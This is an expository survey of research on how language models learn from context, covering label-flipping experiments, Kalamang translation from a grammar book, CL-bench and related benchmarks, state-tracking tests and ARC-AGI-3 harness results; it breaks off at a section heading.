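Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran the other two label tests on models of widely varying sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. To test flipping, they reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt but graded answers against the true labels. With every label reversed, a model that followed the prompt's labels perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as usual.

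Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, so the examples cancelled its expectations without reversing them. The accuracy of OpenAI's later model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three times out of four. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. Larger models presumably have stronger priors about sentiment, yet their answers changed more, so they must also get more evidence from each example.

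Wei and colleagues then replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones lost little. Large models also gained more from extra examples.

Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning a new mapping but worse at overriding a familiar one. With meaningless labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model beat the original by 9.6%. With all labels flipped, a model that follows the examples should score below chance against the original labels. One untuned PaLM model scored 31%, but no tuned one fell below chance. This is not a general rule, since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, could override familiar labels.

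Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 classification datasets, using three families of models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The arbitrary labels were numbers, reassigned for every prompt because models tend to associate "0" with negative. They used scores with random labels to measure task recognition. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, but neither larger models nor more examples improved on this.

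Scores with arbitrary numbers in place of the real labels measured task learning. They started lower and rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's 66-billion-weight model OPT did as well with numbers as with real labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models with at most 13 billion weights, which is why they saw mainly recognition.

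The amount learned in these tests is small, however. If a model can already tell praise from complaint, the prompt only has to settle whether praise is 0 or 1, which is one bit of information. A task with six classes has 720 possible assignments of labels, so specifying one takes less than ten bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might be matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which they said could count as an advanced form of recognition. Wei and colleagues gave models a harder task, classifying lists of numbers by a linear rule that matched no familiar category. Sufficiently large models could do this too.

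### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a small language of western New Guinea, gives a model much more to learn. It has almost no presence on the web, so a language model can't have picked it up in pretraining. Tanzer and colleagues used it for a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English. Several developers of long-context models adopted the test. *MiniMax-01* (2025) uses it and puts the whole-book prompt at about 133,000 tokens.

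Tanzer and colleagues took their results as evidence that models can learn from linguistic description. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped with translation. They separated its translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one part at a time. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap in letters and words with a human translation.

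| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

A bare word list helped more than an explanation nine times as long. The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book led by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but its lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the example sentences neatly with word-by-word notes. A simple statistical model predicted the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations probably helped mostly because they mentioned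 useful words.

Gemini did learn something new here, since its score for translating into Kalamang tripled once it had the book. It mainly learned which words and phrases correspond, and there is little sign that it applied the grammar rules the book explains. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small, much simpler translation model on the same sentences for an hour on a single graphics processor, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang.

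A linguist wrote the grammar to describe the language, not to teach it, so translation may be a poor test of the explanations. Aycock and colleagues therefore also had Gemini label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical function. The model got 21.0% of the parts right with the explanations and 45.4% with the examples. Adding a list of the language's general features, such as its word order, to the examples raised the score only to 46.1%.

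Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and later findings are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Manchu in which dictionaries helped and grammar hardly helped, and a study of constructed languages in which models had a measurable ability to learn from grammatical descriptions.

Their own experiment tested whether a model can get better at using such material. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on prompts that contained dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for little-documented languages. The only reward was the overlap between the model's translation and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On five languages outside this training, including Kalamang, the model's average rose from 0.18 to 0.27, while ordinary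 fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered it to 0.09. On varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language that was in the training data, fine-tuning scored higher, at 0.60 against 0.52. Reinforcement learning taught the model something about using a dictionary and examples that carried over to other languages, while fine-tuning mostly taught it Romansh. Some of the five languages, such as Guarani, appear on the web, so only the Kalamang result, a rise from 0.26 to 0.35, comes from a language that was entirely new to the model.

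### A strict definition of learning

The label and translation experiments rely on an informal idea of learning. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper revised in 2026, starts from a formal one. It adapts a standard framework in learning theory called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner $f$ sees labelled examples from a distribution $P$, which says how likely each kind of input is. To count as having learned the task, it must satisfy

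$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $E$ is a new set of test cases, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate it may make and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding that rate. The test cases may come from any distribution $Q$ over the same kind of input, and not only from $P$. For example, a model that saw Tollgate rounds in which sevens were rare would also have to predict rounds full of sevens. The usual form of PAC learning draws the test cases from the same distribution as the examples, so this is a stricter demand.

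The definition does not require a learner to change its weights. A frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can be $f$, so de Wynter concludes that in-context learning qualifies as learning in principle. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model meets the definition in practice.

De Wynter gave nine tasks to four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Some required a model to decide whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros, whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a list of moves led out of a maze. The strings used arbitrary symbols so that knowledge of English would not help. For each task, de Wynter built five test sets, one from the same distribution as the examples and four increasingly different from it, for instance with longer strings or larger mazes. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model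 made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had truly learned the task could score at most 95%.

Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. Performance varied greatly between tasks. With the best prompt for each, the models averaged 94% at spotting a fixed pattern in a string, 63% at checking a path through a maze and 61% at checking reversals. The pattern and maze tasks count as equally simple in theory, because a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve either. When the models had to calculate the final balance of a vending machine instead of answering yes or no, they averaged 16%, and extra examples made almost no difference.

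Accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the examples. It fell fastest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than three times as fast as with examples alone, although such prompts gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. The rate varied so much from task to task that these averages are only a rough guide. De Wynter interprets the pattern as a sign that the model fits whatever regularities its examples happen to contain, including irrelevant ones.

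The wording of the prompt mattered less as the number of examples grew. With random words in place of the instructions, the models started with low accuracy, zero on some tasks, but came close to their normal accuracy once they had enough examples. Also scrambling the reasoning steps inside the examples reduced average accuracy to 23%, though GPT-4o still reached 63% on the even-zeros task with 100 examples. GPT-4o did as well as usual or better when every example had a negative label. It can't have inferred the boundary between yes and no from examples on only one side, so part of its success must have come from something else, such as the task description. Min and colleagues saw a similar result with random labels.

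De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The evidence supports this for the models in the study. It is weaker evidence that in-context learning is less robust than other kinds of learning, because the conventional classifiers de Wynter trained for comparison also got worse on shifted test cases in every task but one. These classifiers beat the language models' average in about half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100.

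All four models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and expects them to do better but remain brittle. With artificial strings, a model also lacks the background knowledge that helps it with real documents, so its accuracy on the strings probably understates what it could learn from a manual.

### Facts in context and facts in the weights

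Fine-tuning is another point of comparison, because it is uncontroversially a form of learning. If a model learns more from a text in its context than from training on the same text, recognition alone can't easily explain the result.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented facts. One dataset described fictional celebrities, for example by giving a name followed by the film that person had directed. The test gave the film and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to give names that had been answers during training, whatever the question.

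A richer dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words, so that "gruds are abmes" might stand for "dogs are mammals". The model had to reverse these statements or combine them, for example by concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Learning from context did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. It had almost no advantage for categories about which the texts gave only one fact. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, probably because related facts in other documents pointed to the same answer.

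The researchers expanded the training set with rephrasings, reversals and inferences that a model wrote after reading the training texts in context. This improved fine-tuning, which now matched in-context learning on the celebrities and often beat it on the nonsense categories. The weights could therefore hold the facts in a flexible form, but only after a model had used in-context learning to write out what followed from them.

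Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. They invented small grammars that generate strings of symbols and gave the strings, without instructions, to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a new grammatical string than to one with a single error. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

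Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the context, the model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, though a few models, including Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned versions. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on altered grammars, with one to five rules changed, the two methods tied, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original. But on an older dataset of English sentences, fine-tuning also generalised better to unfamiliar cases. The researchers suspect that some models had seen parts of that dataset in pretraining.

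| What the model has to do | Better method |
|---|---|
| Reverse or combine stated facts (Lampinen and colleagues) | Context; fine-tuning catches up with expanded data |
| Draw conclusions about a category from one fact (Lampinen and colleagues) | Little difference |
| Judge new strings from the same grammar (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, especially with many examples |
| Judge strings from an altered grammar (Ghosh and colleagues) | Little difference |

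Learning from context works better when the information is already explicit and the model needs to use it in a new way, while fine-tuning works better when the model has to extract a pattern from many examples and the test resembles those examples. Neither comparison covers the largest models.

### Scale and distance from training

Theory allows for both accounts. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn any of them efficiently from a prompt, mostly by identifying which one it is. The proof assumes that the task is in the mixture. In their regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues showed that networks trained on enough different tasks can also solve tasks they weren't trained on.

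In the label experiments, models of every size showed task recognition, while task learning grew with size and appeared at different sizes for different tasks. With meaningless labels, PaLM did no better than guessing on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, at 8 and 62 billion weights, and succeeded only at 540 billion. It succeeded on sentiment at a much smaller size. Size is only part of the explanation. Among the models Ghosh and colleagues tested, Mistral's 7-billion-weight model learned better from context than its 12-billion-weight one, and Llama 2 did better than the newer Llama 3.1, probably because of differences in pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context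 learning.

A task can be far from training because its facts, its rule or its symbols are new. Models cope best with new facts. The rules of Tollgate are new to a model, but applying them takes only reasoning that is familiar from other card games. Kalamang's vocabulary was also new, but translating with a word list is a familiar task. De Wynter's models found it much harder to infer an unfamiliar rule from examples alone, and a good score on one such rule was a poor guide to the score on the next. New symbols can be an obstacle even when the rule stays the same. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote one grammar in tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining, performance fell most when the model learned from context and hardly changed when it was fine-tuned.

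## How well do models learn from documents and conversations?

Experiments with flipped labels or a single grammar book test one kind of learning at a time. But to use a product manual or a month of group chat, a model has to find the parts that matter, work out how they fit together and act on them. Several teams published benchmarks for this in 2026. Leading models have solved at most about a quarter of the tasks on benchmarks that require every detail to be right, though many of the failed answers are mostly right.

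### CL-bench

The most direct of these tests is CL-bench, the benchmark of invented, altered and obscure material that Dou and colleagues released in February 2026. Experts spent about 20 hours writing each of its 500 contexts and the accompanying tasks. They altered some real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, so a model answering those tasks from memory would be wrong. Without the contexts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best model at launch, solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

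With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average.

| Category | What a context might contain | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The law of a fictional country | 663 | 8,300 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | The rules of a new game | 566 | 12,200 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
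| Discovery and simulation | Measurements from an experiment | 199 | 16,700 | 11.8% | 18.1% |
| All | | 1,899 | 10,400 | 17.2% | 23.7% |

A model solves a task only if its answer meets every item on a checklist that the experts wrote for that task. The checklists contain 31,607 items, called rubrics, or 16.6 per task on average. One rubric requires an answer to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as $447 million net or $533 million gross.

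Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, and the other eight models scored between 13% and 18%. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 18.1% because it more often failed to track cause and effect in long contexts and broke constraints stated in the material.

All ten models date from 2025, so these launch results don't measure what models can do now. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

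Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last category to the difficulty of induction, since a model must work out a law from data instead of applying one stated in the text. Their detailed results only partly support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models scored below 11% in simulated environments. The inputs in this category are also about twice as long as those on domain knowledge, and length alone could lower the scores.

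The way a context presents its knowledge also matters. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying written laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Qwen 3 Max did more than 25 points worse on legal advice tasks, which require weighing evidence and judging a case, than on the regulation tasks. Both kinds of task concern law, but a model can look up the relevant clause in a regulation, much as it would in a reference manual.

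### How the answers go wrong

In one task, the model turns operators' requests into commands for SkyNet Logistics, a fictional drone delivery company. The context is the documentation for the company's software, which covers logging in, navigation, payloads and safety. An operator wants drone D-998 to take an urgent load of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind. The operator insists on skipping the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the documentation. The model's instructions are to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

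Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the override, but its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four rubrics, so it counted as a failure.

The model only had to check whether a name appeared in the documentation to refuse the override, but writing the alternative required it to combine a safety rule with functions from other modules and the details of the request. Few people would want to give partial credit for a flight without airspace clearance. The score treats the missing drone number the same way, although that is a different kind of mistake, since the model had the number in the request and didn't use it.

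Some failures have little to do with the new knowledge. In another task, GPT-5.2 had to use a table of an electron's positions to work out the angle at which it entered a magnetic field. The model calculated the correct angle but failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the positions.

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in failed answers into four types, and one answer could contain several.

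| Error | Share of failed answers, by model |
|---|---|
| Ignored relevant information in the context | 55% to 66% |
| Used the information wrongly | 60% to 66% |
| Broke the required format | 33% to 46% |
| Refused to answer | 0.3% to 3% |

Stronger models ignored the context less often, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant information in 55% of its failures and misused it in 62%, compared with 66% and 60% for DeepSeek V3.2. Models therefore seem to get better at paying attention to the material sooner than they get better at understanding it. The high rate of format errors means that CL-bench partly tests whether a model follows instructions. Because one answer can have several types of error, the table doesn't show how many answers failed on format alone.

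More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7% at its highest. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained the most, at 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse on several kinds of task. The benefit tended to be larger for long contexts.

### What a strict score measures

A low solving rate does not mean that most of each answer is wrong. Suppose a model meets each rubric with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then solves a task with $n$ rubrics with probability

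$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}$$

A model that meets each rubric independently with probability $p = 0.9$ would meet all of them on about 17% of tasks with the average of 16.6 rubrics, which happens to match the average of the ten models. The same model would solve 59% of tasks with five rubrics but only 4% of those with thirty.

A model that misses one rubric is likely to miss others in the same task, because one misunderstanding can spoil several parts of an answer. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* listed results for six systems that combine GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with software for working through long contexts. They met between 51% and 63% of the rubrics and solved between 12% and 26% of the tasks. The most basic system met 54.5% of the rubrics and solved 14% of the tasks, but it would have solved only about one task in 24,000 if its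 errors had been independent.

So two very different models can both have a solving rate of about 17%. One might miss only one or two rubrics in each task it fails, while the other might miss all of them. The rate at which a model meets individual rubrics helps to tell them apart. The 26% on Wizwand's list is not a new record over GPT-5.1's 23.7%, because all six solving rates on the list are even whole numbers, which suggests a small sample, perhaps 50 tasks.

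#### The judge

GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, using only the answer and the rubrics, not the context. To check whether it favoured its own answers, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade as well. Both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts also found over 90% of them correct.

An error rate of several percent is still large next to a solving rate of around 20%. If 20 of 100 answers deserved to pass and the judge got 8 verdicts wrong, the measured rate could be anywhere from 12% (all 8 wrongly failed) to 28% (all 8 wrongly passed). Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, and the same judge graded every model, so the large gaps between models are probably real, though gaps of one or two points may not be.

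#### No human baseline

Dou and colleagues did not measure how well people do on CL-bench, because the experts who wrote each context already know the answers and other people may lack the background to understand it. The researchers suggest testing newcomers to a field after a fixed time studying the material. Until someone does this, CL-bench can rank models but can't show how far they are from a careful human reader. A person who read 26 pages on an unfamiliar subject and then had to meet 17 requirements from a hidden checklist would probably fail some tasks too.

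### Chats, notes and activity logs

The same groups at Tencent and Fudan published *CL-bench Life* (2026) in April to test models on everyday material such as group chats, which, unlike manuals, are not organised for readers. It has 405 contexts with one task each, split into three equal sets.

- **Communication:** private chats, group conversations, meeting transcripts and online discussions.
- **Fragments and revisions:** personal notes, news snippets and the edit histories of documents.
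- **Activity records:** game logs, bank transactions, browsing histories and fitness diaries.

In one task, the model reads a long group chat in which a book club plans a dinner. The date and venue change several times, and members drop in and out. The model has to combine information from different messages to work out the final plan, who is coming and whether the plan suits the preferences members mentioned.

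At launch, ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% with the contexts and only 1.7% without them. By June 2026, BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* had described a later round with twelve models, in which the average rose to 14.5% and GPT-5.5 had the best score, 22.2%.

A task again counts as solved only if the answer meets every rubric, and there are 13.2 rubrics per task on average. If meeting 60% of them were enough, GPT-5.4 would have solved about 77% of the tasks. More than half of its answers were therefore largely right but incomplete or wrong in some detail. In one case it had to find someone's biggest recurring expense in four months of bank statements. It correctly named convenience stores, but it got the monthly totals wrong, misclassified cash withdrawals and added speculation that the statements didn't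 support. Such an answer might be good enough for someone who wants to know where their money goes, but not for someone preparing a tax return.

Models did best on group conversations and game logs, where several solved about 30% or more of the tasks. They did worst on long-term self-tracking, such as workout logs from before and after an injury, where no model solved more than 10.4%. With the workout logs, a model has to tell real recovery from a plateau by comparing many small entries, none of which contains a comment on the trend.

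The errors also differed from those on CL-bench. Models ignored relevant information in 35% to 45% of failures but misused it in 76% to 84%, and format errors were much rarer. In group conversations, the most common mistake was confusing people's roles. One chat involved three colleagues, Alice, Brenda and Clara, who answered questions about recipes and gardening. Clara made the final decisions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Alice as the boss because she had created the channel and set its working rules. The model then got the rest of the reporting lines wrong too.

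Trying again did not help much. On a sample of 50 tasks, the share that a model solved at least once levelled off after about eight attempts. The share that it solved on every attempt fell steeply, even for GPT-5.4 with only four attempts, so a user who gets one good answer can't count on getting another.

Because most answers fail, two judges will often agree by chance. If each of them passed a random 14% of the answers, they would agree on 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

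$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. Values for the other pairs of judges were slightly higher. Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.71 substantial agreement, but these two judges still disagreed on 7% of verdicts, on a benchmark where the average model passes 14%.

AA-Briefcase, a harder test that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also released in June, has 91 tasks from office projects that span several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, chat threads and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the most rubrics but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only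 be found by combining several sources. Because models also have to find the right files, a failure may come from the search instead of the reading.

### Does length explain the failures?

On CL-bench, models scored lower on tasks with longer contexts. Most solved 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longer tasks, solving 16.2%. Dou and colleagues also report results for inputs of more than 120,000 tokens, but their summary of the data lists the longest input as 65,000 tokens, so those results are omitted here.

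On CL-bench Life, the pattern mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. Both comparisons use different tasks at different lengths, so they can't isolate the effect of length. A long context in CL-bench is often a dense rule book or a large set of measurements. In CL-bench Life, the longest contexts are activity records, including the game logs on which models did relatively well.

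Collections of documents can be far larger than any context window. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) contains generated internal documents for four fictional companies with between 12 and 10,000 employees. The largest collections exceed 230,000 documents, and each company's documents are consistent because they come from a single evolving record. Five models did worse as the collections approached a realistic size. Even at 50 tokens per document, 230,000 documents would fill a million-token window more than eleven times, so a system has to select what to read. The decline may therefore reflect difficulty in choosing documents as well as difficulty in learning from them.

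### Finding a fact and keeping up with changes

In the best-known test of long inputs, called "needle in a haystack", researchers hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that earlier models failed even this simple test, and that a model can accept a long input without handling it well. Newer tests such as RULER add tasks that require a model to follow a chain of references or combine facts from several places.

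Attention is good at finding a relevant sentence, because the question and the sentence usually share words or meaning. But learning from a text often means answering a question that no sentence in it answers. In Tollgate, a model can easily find the rule that a seven reverses the order of the cards until another seven appears. To know whether the order is reversed now, it has to count all the sevens so far. Finding the latest seven is not enough, since that card may have reversed the order or restored it.

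*StateBench*, which the research institute Ai2 announced in November 2026, measures this difference. It gives the example of a mystery novel in which "John gave Mary the knife" just before a murder. A reader who misses that sentence will suspect the wrong person. The benchmark replaces the novel with long lists of changes to variables, which come in four kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | What a reader needs in order to know the final value |
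|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | The line that sets it |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest line that sets it |
| Updated from its own value | `x = x + 5` | Every addition since the last time it was set |
| Swapped with another | `x` and `y` trade values | The changes to every variable it may have traded with |

The sevens in Tollgate work like a variable whose new value depends on its old one. If the game also had a card that made two players swap hands, tracking one player's cards would require tracking the other's too.

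In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) derived four versions of each problem from the same source. The versions have the same number of variables and place the changes at the same positions, so a difference in scores reflects the kind of change. They tested four models released in 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four did well when values were written once or overwritten. On the other two kinds of change, their scores fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the largest context windows. This is the clearest evidence that length by itself lowers accuracy, but only when the answer depends on many parts of the text.

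This is partly because errors accumulate. A model that followed each change correctly 99.9% of the time would get through 1,000 changes without a mistake only 37% of the time. When a variable is overwritten, earlier mistakes don't carry over, because the latest line replaces the old value.

The network's design also matters. Petty and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on problems with up to 256 changes, then tested them on as many as 64,000. Recurrent networks, which keep a running internal state, solved the three easier kinds at every length. Transformers got worse on longer problems, some immediately and others after about ten times the training length, and they did not fully learn swaps even on short problems. The team also proved that an idealised transformer can solve the three easier kinds at any length but not swaps in general, given a widely held assumption in complexity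 theory. This limit applies to a network that answers without writing out intermediate steps, so a reasoning model can in principle get around it.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, helps explain these results. It reports that language models gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear, instead of updating a picture of the situation as they read. This works for a fact stated in one place, but poorly for a value that depends on a thousand earlier steps in order.

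The tests are artificial, and the layout of a problem affects the result. Open models with 7 billion weights or fewer did much better when the lists looked like RULER problems than when they looked like spreadsheet cells, even though the changes were identical. A system that can run code may avoid the difficulty. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a short program that solved all 15 of its test documents and took under a millisecond to process 1,000 swaps. But the program depended on every line having the same format, which is not the case in chats and novels.

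In conversations, models show the same weakness when they rely on outdated information. A user may say in March that they are vegetarian and in June that they have started eating fish. A system that saves notes could retrieve both statements and still recommend the wrong restaurant. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found such errors on existing benchmarks even when the system had retrieved all the relevant information. It then tested memory systems and long-context models on 234 scenarios spanning several sessions, and all of them struggled. A method that marks old facts as replaced and prompts the model to work out the current situation again scored up to 1.8 times as high as the best rival built on the same model.

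## Do models improve through their own trial and error?

A model learning by trial and error gets the information it needs only by acting, whereas a manual or a group chat already contains that information, even if the model has to piece it together. A model learning this way has to choose what to try, notice what happened and do better the next time. Its weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns must remain in its context, or in notes and files it can read later.

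Two reports published within a week of each other in July 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the same models improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no sign that GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 improved over 30 playthroughs. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, found that both models kept improving for 12 hours on tasks ranging from software engineering to mathematical proof. Two other benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and Continual Learning Bench, help explain the conflict because researchers have run the same models on them with and without their earlier experience.

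That comparison is a control, like the runs in which Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts from the models.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Someone who played Tollgate without the page of rules would have to learn from lost rounds that sevens reverse the order. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the ARC Prize Foundation puts models in a similar position. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing happens between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

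Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was half as long as two separate programs combined. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the organisers test models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

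People can solve every game, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. If this baseline is $h$ and the model needs $a$ actions, where $a$ is larger than $h$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

of the credit for the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore keeps only 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Reasoning costs nothing, since only moves in the game count.

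People also struggle to score highly on this scale. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

#### Two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls what information it receives, what it keeps and which actions it can take. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 was deliberately plain and the same for every company's model. In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 7.8% with this harness.

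The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping entries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

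When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and uses compaction for long games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
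|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and the games were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what Astra could retain from one move to the next. When its reasoning state was preserved, the effort setting hardly mattered. With notes alone, more reasoning usually helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much each turn. However, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. The best run with preserved state also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with notes alone.

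#### Astra's notes

Astra's notes show some of what it learned, in a shorthand that it made up as it played each game. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, one plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to parts that Astra named by colour number. Other entries recorded where to click for each operation. In another game, a note gave the turn, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

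In a separate trial, Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened, which suggests it was doing more than memorising winning moves. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code.

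#### How much the score shows

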